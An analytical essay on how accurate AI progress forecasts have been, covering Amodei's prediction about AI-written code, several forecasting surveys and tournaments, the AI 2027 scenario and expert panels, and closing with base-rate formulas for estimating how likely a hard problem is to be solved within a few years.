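A commentator called chatgpt21 predicted in 2025 that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. Taylor gives the best score at the time as 37.2%, about half the predicted score. Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, came within a point of 75% in November 2026. If we count that as reaching the threshold, the overrun ratio is at least 1.9, and higher if the prediction came after January.

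Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 is too ambiguous for anyone to calculate a ratio. One reading requires only a model that knows more facts than any person, and such a model may have existed before he made the forecast. In 2025 Musk chose a stricter definition, smarter than any human at anything. He also moved his deadline a year later and became more confident, saying that this might happen in 2025 and would happen in 2026 "for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI has not reached that threshold. For example, Waymo's cars still have trouble with roadworks that most drivers manage easily.

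Taylor also collected predictions about 2026, and some of them can already be graded. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of the year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by about March, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. That figure comes from METR's benchmark and means success about half the time, so Schrittwieser was right if 50% reliability is enough. OpenAI was too cautious in expecting AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, because the Riemann hypothesis was settled more than a year before 2028. David Patterson was certain that AI capable of doing all jobs would arrive by the end of 2026, and saw "zero chance" that it wouldn't. Unless it arrives this month, his forecast will get a Brier score of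 1, the worst possible.

### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made the best-known short-term prediction about programming in March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event (transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He thought a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that twelve months on, AI "may" be producing practically all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

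People often repeat the twelve-month claim without the "may". They also sometimes attach 70% or 80% confidence to the code prediction, but Amodei gave that figure for his claim that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. The larger problem is that he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was wrong by a wide margin. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that American programmers added to open-source projects on GitHub in December 2024. In the middle of 2026, well after Amodei's deadline, JetBrains Research asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their previous month's work for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said that agents had written about 47% of their code, and that they had written 38% with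 some help from AI and 27% by hand. These add up to 112% because people chose from ranges. Even if we count all the code in the middle group as written by AI, its share is 85/112, or about 76%.

A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In September 2025, as the six months ran out, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of it. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this at the time. Based partly on conversations with Anthropic staff, it put AI's share of merged code, the code accepted into the company's shared codebase, nearer 50%. Including scripts that are run once and thrown away would have brought the share closer to 90%. Taylor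 marked the prediction false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure.

Anthropic later published its own figures, in which Claude's share of merged lines rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to the company's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution. If a contribution is roughly the same as a merged line, Anthropic crossed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. He allowed up to six months, so the overrun ratio is between 2.3 and 3. Redwood Research had expected a total of 9 to 15 months, which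 was closer but probably still a little early.

Amodei's March 2025 prediction came true late at his own company and, as of the summer of 2026, had not come true for programmers in general. But he was right about the direction, and anyone who dismissed the prediction as absurd would have been badly prepared for 2026. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the AI-generated share of Google's new code as 25% in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, lists claims from other companies, including 60% at Airbnb and about 50% at Robinhood, but warns that some companies count new code and others count code that AI only assisted with.

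AI's share of code is also a poor measure of what AI has achieved. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, then starts using an agent that adds 900 lines of rarely used tests and charts. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes 100 lines a day. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, while METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had only about doubled in speed. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software companies released. Even if Amodei's prediction had come true on time, it would not have meant ten times as much software.

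### An investor's scorecard

Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, publishes the annual State of AI Report, which ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The firm grades all of them in the following year's edition, so the record includes the failures. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial successes and 23 were misses.

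The success rate is 48% if partial successes count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. The choice matters even more for the latest set, which had two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can judge for themselves.

Many of the wrong predictions were too early. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. No one had by the deadline, but companies passed that figure later. Other predictions named the right trend but the wrong company, as McLau did. With half credit for partial successes, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on the AI industry, 63% on research and 38% on investment, though only four were about investment.

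The State of AI Report's 48% success rate can't be compared with the one success in twelve in Taylor's collection. Taylor's collection includes claims that hardly anyone expected to come true, such as AI replacing half of all white-collar jobs within six months, while the State of AI Report mixes bold claims with modest ones. It also doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so we can't calculate a Brier score or tell whether its forecasters were overconfident. They were almost perfectly calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they were 80% sure.

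### How silence distorts the record

A group of forecasters can be well calibrated as a whole and still have a poor public record. Suppose 100 researchers consider 50 possible breakthroughs. For each one, 80 of them say it has a 10% chance of happening within a year and the other 20, who are not always the same people, say 60%. The average forecast is 20%, and ten of the breakthroughs happen, as that average implies. But only the researchers who say 60% publish their forecasts, because the others don't think a 10% chance is worth announcing. A reader who checks the published forecasts finds that events given a 60% chance happened only 20% of the time. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.32, twice the 0.16 for the group's average, and the reader wrongly concludes that AI researchers as a group are very overconfident.

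This conclusion is fair to the 20 people who published on each question, though not to the 80 who said nothing. The 20 gave a 60% probability to events that were no likelier than any others. If each researcher had been well calibrated, their 60% forecasts would have come true 60% of the time, however few of them were published. The selection effect that Taylor describes is therefore a good defence of the field, but it does little to defend the field's boldest members. Someone deciding whether to believe the next bold post should care mainly about how earlier bold posts turned out.

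Deadlines also distort the record, because predictions with the earliest dates are graded first. Until November 2026, every predicted date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had passed was too early, which made forecasters look consistently too optimistic. When Alpöge published the proof, all the later dates were shown to be too late at once. Similarly, nobody can show that a prediction of human-level AI in 2060 is too pessimistic until human-level AI arrives.

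AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that the median forecast of human-level AI is less than a decade earlier when people volunteer predictions than when they answer a survey, and around two decades earlier when forecasters come from an unusually optimistic group. These guesses can't be applied directly to one-year forecasts, because a shift of two decades is longer than the whole forecast period.

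### Reasons to promise and reasons to doubt

AI companies have reasons to promise quick results, since a short deadline can attract investors, customers and staff, and executives rarely lose money when they miss one. Redwood Research argued that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own prediction look correct. Infobae notes that the 90% figure also works as an advertisement, since Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code.

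Some evidence suggests that people claim more in casual statements than in careful ones. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later the company measured more than 80%, and in a September filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences, it claimed only that the share was above 90%. Part of the gap comes from differences in what was counted. Anthropic explains that its leaders' higher estimates include scripts and experimental code, and that its own measure misses some of Claude's work. But the looser ways of counting all favoured the company's product.

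It is harder to show that money makes people predict earlier dates. In Armstrong's breakdown, futurists were nearly as likely as AGI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, although most futurists don't sell AI. Several of the failed predictions in Taylor's collection came from social media commentators with no obvious product to promote. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to promise great discoveries in 2026, but it promised very small ones. Sincere enthusiasm about AI explains most of these cases at least as well as money does, and sincere enthusiasts are also the people most likely to start AI companies.

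Scepticism can also be rewarding. Sceptics sound sober, get invited to comment when a product disappoints, and seldom face the ridicule that follows a failed promise. Amodei told his audience in March 2025 that if progress stopped, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. But there is hardly any evidence on whether such rewards change what people predict. Marcus has built much of his reputation on criticising AI, and his prediction about 2025 was specific and correct. That is weak evidence about his motives or skill, because most dramatic developments suggested for a given year don't happen that year, so a forecaster who always says no will usually be right.

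People protect their own records when they judge their predictions. Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" although it held on only some of Anthropic's teams. Brooks has still not marked his 2032 prediction about driverless taxis as wrong. Both had used terms they could interpret after the fact, "the code" in Amodei's case and "arbitrary" pick-up points in Brooks's.

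## The record of surveys, tournaments and scenarios

Organisers of surveys and tournaments ask every participant the same questions and count cautious answers along with bold ones. This removes most of the distortion that arises when people with cautious views stay silent. The organisers still decide what to ask and whom to invite, and both choices affect the results.

### What researchers expected in 2016

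In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top forty hit, would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) graded the median answers six and a half years later. To allow for the year of work, it considered what should have been feasible after five and a half years.

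By this count, AI had done ten of the tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine. Some of the verdicts were debatable, so Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of seven to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

That is a good result, but mostly because the researchers got the total number of successes right. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have scored 0.22 by giving every task a 28% chance, so the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks improved the score only slightly. However, Levermore's method put them at a disadvantage by treating a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten as a 10% forecast, although the researchers presumably thought the chance after five and a half years was higher.

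AI progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. The results for text generation, coding and robotics fit the idea that checkable problems get solved sooner, but the result for game playing does not, because games are among the easiest tasks to score.

The wording of the questions also made a large difference to the answers. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of writing a top forty hit, the median answer was ten. When it asked for the probability that AI could do so within ten years, the median was 27.5%, rather than the 50% implied by the first answer.

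### A tournament that underestimated AI

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

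| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster whose median for a test score was exactly right would give only about a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, so nobody should expect a figure near 100%. By that standard, the experts did reasonably well on the reading test, and both groups did badly on the rest. The four results are related, because language models in general improved faster than expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to be wrong about all four.

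In the same tournament, forecasters made the opposite mistake about other technologies and overestimated their progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

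In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions. So we can't conclude from the AI results that experts are better forecasters. They may just be more optimistic about their own fields, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

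The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. Still, someone who argues from commercial demand claims to know something the trend line leaves out. The tournament gives no sign that such knowledge helped, although it wasn't designed to test that.

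### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 with a very different group. Epoch AI reports that the 421 forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good:

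| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less surprising than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was still open. About two thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the overestimate for that benchmark, although Epoch AI doubted this at the time.

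The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some forecasters made theirs worse by assuming, reasonably, that companies had a commercial incentive not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

They were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the 3.4-fold growth they expected to the correct baseline gives a forecast of about $21.8 billion. The outdated baseline therefore explains about 40% of the error, and underestimated growth explains the rest.

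The forecasters also did worse on other questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave 60%, 65% and 30% chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour, and biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasters' Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. However, three questions about one company's risk levels can't show much about forecasting skill.

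Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, made similar errors. In a Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra reports having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which Cotra had predicted would be about $17 billion. The usual complaint is the opposite, that AI does well on tests and disappoints as a business.

### How far AI 2027 fell behind

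*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario of AI's next few years with many specific numbers. Early in 2026, the writers graded their own measurable predictions for 2025, giving each a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 0.65. If that pace had continued, the overrun ratio would have been about 1.5.

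Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 0.75. The team, which was grading its own forecasts, instead averaged the results within each category first so that computing power would not dominate. This gave a less flattering pace of between 0.58 and 0.66.

The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure uses a typical run of the team's forecasting model, and the lower one uses the curve it had published, which contained an error. The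 team reported both figures, so critics and supporters could each accurately cite the one that suited them.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's most important prediction was that AI would speed up AI research, and the team itself estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point.

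By November 2026 this had reversed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal may come from a change in the evidence, since the earlier estimate relied on studies and surveys of how much faster programmers worked, while METR mainly measured how fast one company's models were improving. But a forecaster who had treated 0.65 as a stable correction factor and divided every later date by it would have been badly wrong within a year.

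### The expert panel and the Millennium problems

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The panelists answer a new set of questions about every month.

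In August and September 2025, the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. Fourteen months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

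The question isn't formally settled, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution first. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, noticed Clay's two-year waiting rule. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the rule made success by 2027 nearly impossible, since someone would have had to publish a proof by the end of 2025. He gave a 2% chance of success by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The panel's 10% for 2027 suggests that many experts were forecasting when the problem would be solved and had not accounted for the waiting rule.

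Clay could recognise Alpöge's proof by 2030, but it took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI. Its president told the BBC that the institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. If the LEAP question resolves as yes, the median expert will score 0.64 on the 2030 forecast and Mayland 0.36.

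A single result is weak evidence of the panel's calibration, but the experts' reasons are more informative. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that current AI could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts that a Millennium problem needs. They also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities understood the situation better. They argued that mathematics is verifiable and that current models with better tools would be enough.

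Many in that group also relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his team was close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The optimists were right about the timing, but partly because they relied on a remark about a different company and problem. Globes reports that OpenAI announced a possible Navier–Stokes breakthrough in September 2026, which mathematicians have treated with much more scepticism than Alpöge's proof.

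Other LEAP forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that a 33% score meant solving five of 15 problems, so the surprise depends on a handful of problems.

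In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

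### Errors by type of question

The accuracy of benchmark forecasts seems to depend more on who makes them than on which benchmark they cover. The tournament participants and the LEAP panel, whom the institute selected for their expertise or their record, usually underestimated progress. AI Digest's volunteers, who already believed that AI was moving fast, were about right, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on the one coding benchmark it named. The advantage of forecasters who expect fast progress may not last. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, then predicted a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026, which proved too low when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

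Cotra was also about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores in July. Cotra was similarly confident that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so his proof doesn't strictly refute this forecast, but it makes it look too cautious.

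Everyone who forecast revenue in these exercises guessed too low. But the forecasts all concern the same few companies in the same year, so hundreds of people misjudged one boom, which is closer to one observation than to hundreds. If revenue growth slows sharply in 2027, forecasters who have learned to double their estimates will guess too high. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion.

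Even fewer forecasts about deployment have been graded. Hydrogen and carbon capture spread more slowly than expected, but neither is an AI technology. The best AI example, a forecast about self-driving cars, has not yet resolved. LEAP's median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland expected 2.2%, because he gave more weight to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city.

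Mayland's forecast looks much more likely than the experts', based on a rough estimate from Waymo's figures for September 2026. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, where it has a little over half of its cars. If its other cars were equally busy, it gave around 97,000 a day nationally, or 0.7% of the 13.6 million daily trips that LEAP used as its baseline. The total would have to rise about tenfold by 2027 to match the experts' forecast and about threefold to match Mayland's. Tesla's growing fleet could supply some of the increase.

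This suggests that forecasters underestimate how well AI does on tests and overestimate how fast it spreads in the physical world. The pattern is plausible and fits the history of self-driving cars, but a single unfinished AI forecast is not enough to establish it. None of these exercises has produced a result for general ability, meaning AI that can do nearly everything an expert can.

Short-term forecasting accuracy doesn't yet show who is right about general ability. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk.

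### Forecasts of general ability still to be tested

LEAP's experts expect a long wait for artificial general intelligence, which their survey question defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expected date is 2050. Because that date is conditional, the implied chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

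Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave far earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

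Their main evidence is METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their forecasting model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to distrust the model. They tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new estimates uses the same model but keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, which gives a median of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

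Several of these methods also depend on measurements at a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and much of the case for 2027 would disappear.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind many times. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median for human-level AI from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. The team then moved its forecasts later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April 2026 he moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that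 they felt somewhat more confident. A person who responds to evidence should revise a forecast in both directions, but anyone who plans around the current date should expect it to change again.

Dwarkesh Patel, who had drawn attention to AI's inability to learn on the job, has also changed his forecasts sharply. On 13 November 2026, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). He now expects AI to improve its successors without first solving continual learning, so faster research could lead to continual learning instead of requiring it.

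*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The outcome in 2029 will be only weak evidence of which man is the better forecaster. Suppose that Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, against Erdil's 20%. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo gave it three times the probability that Erdil did, so someone who began by thinking the two equally reliable should be 75% confident that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster. If it doesn't happen, Erdil gave that outcome twice the probability that Kokotajlo did, 80% against 40%, and the same person should be 67% confident that Erdil is better.

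Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be tested sooner. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Neither prediction specifies how reliable the AI must be, though a robot that folds one shirt in a demonstration would be much less impressive than one that does a family's laundry every week.

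## Estimating the chance of a solution within one to three years

Most hard AI problems have no expert panel forecasting them, so anyone who wants the probability of a solution has to estimate it themselves. The obvious starting point is how long researchers have already tried and failed to solve the problem.

### Counting years of failure

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century mathematician, asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, amounts to imagining two extra observations before the record begins, one success and one failure. After n years without a solution to a problem, we have one success in n + 2 observations, so the chance of a solution next year is

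1/(n + 2)

Researchers first described catastrophic forgetting about 37 years ago. If we count continual learning as unsolved since then, the chance of a solution next year is 1/39, or about 2.6%. The chance within three years is 3/41, or about 7.3%.

The rule works badly when the record is short, because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) calculates that someone using it in 1956, when AI research began, would have put the chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years at 91%. Counting in months instead of years would have raised this to 99%, although the problem was the same.

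Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, removed the rule's dependence on the unit of time. If nobody has succeeded in a period T, they put the chance of no success in a further period t at T/(T + t). For continual learning, with T at 37 years and t at one year, the chance of success next year is 1/38, or about 2.6%, which is almost unchanged. They warn that the formula still overestimates the chance of success when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

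A more serious fault for our purposes is that 1990 counts for as much as 2026, although AI research now has far more people and computers.

### Counting effort instead

We can fix this by measuring effort instead of time. Let T be all the work people have done on a problem so far, and t the work they will do over the next year. The chance that the problem is still unsolved a year from now is T/(T + t).

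Suppose that yearly effort has long grown by a factor of g. The total then grows by about the same factor. If effort doubles every year, for example, the yearly amounts might be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31, and next year's 32 brings the total to 63. Since the new total is g times the old one, the chance of no solution next year is 1/g, and

chance of a solution next year = 1 − 1/g

This gives 17% if effort grows by 20% a year (g = 1.2) and 50% if it doubles (g = 2). If extra effort has diminishing returns, useful output grows by a factor of g^λ instead of g, where λ is the exponent from the idea production function. The chance then becomes 1 − g^(−λ), or 29% when g is 2 and λ is 0.5. Over k years of steady growth, it is 1 − g^(−λk).

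The demand argument has force here. When effort doubles every year, researchers will do as much work next year as in the whole history of the problem, so decades of failure are only weak evidence against success. Davidson similarly concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not enough to justify a very low probability of building it in the following 16 years.

But g measures growth in the total effort so far, which one year's bigger budget may hardly change. If effort has been growing by 5% a year, a normal year adds about 5% to the total. Doubling next year's budget adds 10% instead, which raises the chance of a solution from 5% to 9%. In the sources Davidson collected, estimates of the growth of AI research before 2020 range from 3% to 21% a year, which corresponds to a yearly chance of 3% to 17%.

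### What a doubling is worth

Using 1 − 1/g also assumes that each doubling of total effort has an even chance of solving the problem, however many doublings have already failed. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains where this assumption could come from. If we have no idea whether a problem needs ten years of one person's work or ten million, we have no reason to favour any particular scale. The chance that the problem is still unsolved should then fall as some power of total effort. But this reasoning doesn't determine the power, and the chance of success per doubling is 50% only if the power is 1.

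The article also offers a simpler model, in which a problem needs between one and 1,000 times the effort already spent, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the next doubling has about a 10% chance of success and the next three together have about 30%.

Davidson preferred to treat each 1% rise in total effort as a trial. The starting chance of success per trial comes from the record of comparable projects, and it falls as failures accumulate. Davidson rejected treating each year of a researcher's work as an equal trial because, if effort grows exponentially, a forecaster who did this would be as confident of a solution in the next year after 1,000 years of failure as before.

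This makes a large difference to continual learning. Suppose that 37 years ago we would have given a 1% chance of a solution within a year, and that total effort has since grown by 4.3% a year, Davidson's figure for typical research. A doubling contains as many 1% steps as about 16.5 of those years. The chance that the next doubling brings a solution is

16.5/(99 + 37 + 16.5) = 11%

The 99 is the number of imagined failures implied by a starting chance of 1 in 100, and the 37 is the number of years of actual failure. A starting chance of 1 in 50 gives 16%, and 1 in 300 gives 5%. One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial", let alone give it a probability. The starting chance is certainly a guess, but a forecast of 50% per doubling is a much bolder one.

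### A test on self-driving cars

A forecaster at the end of 2015 might reasonably have expected total effort on self-driving cars to double every year for five years, since Google had spent $1.1 billion by then and the whole industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. With λ = 1, the chance of a solution by the end of 2020 would then be 1 − 1/32, or 97%.

If "solved" means a driverless taxi service open to everyone in a major city, Waymo reached that threshold only in June 2024, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94. Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs began just before the deadline, so a forecaster with a looser threshold could have claimed success. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers the estimate to 82%, which is still far too high. Davidson's method gives 39% if we again use a starting chance of 1% and count from 1987, when researchers could already show a car driving itself near Munich.

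A single case can't settle which formula is best, and self-driving cars are a biased choice because they are famous for arriving late. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, would probably have favoured the more aggressive formula. But 1 − 1/g is likely to be too high for products, because some work, such as driving enough miles to discover rare faults, can't be hurried by hiring more people. The formula also ignores the state of current technology, so it gives some chance of success tomorrow even if today's best system is obviously nowhere near ready. When Davidson corrected for this by assuming that nobody would build AGI before 2025, the central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

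### When present methods cannot work

So far we have assumed that enough effort will eventually solve the problem. Present methods may be incapable of it, as alchemists' methods were incapable of making gold. Let q be the chance of this, and let s be the chance of success next year if the methods can work. The overall chance of success is (1 − q) × s. If the year passes without a solution, Bayes' rule gives a new value for q:

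new q = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − s))

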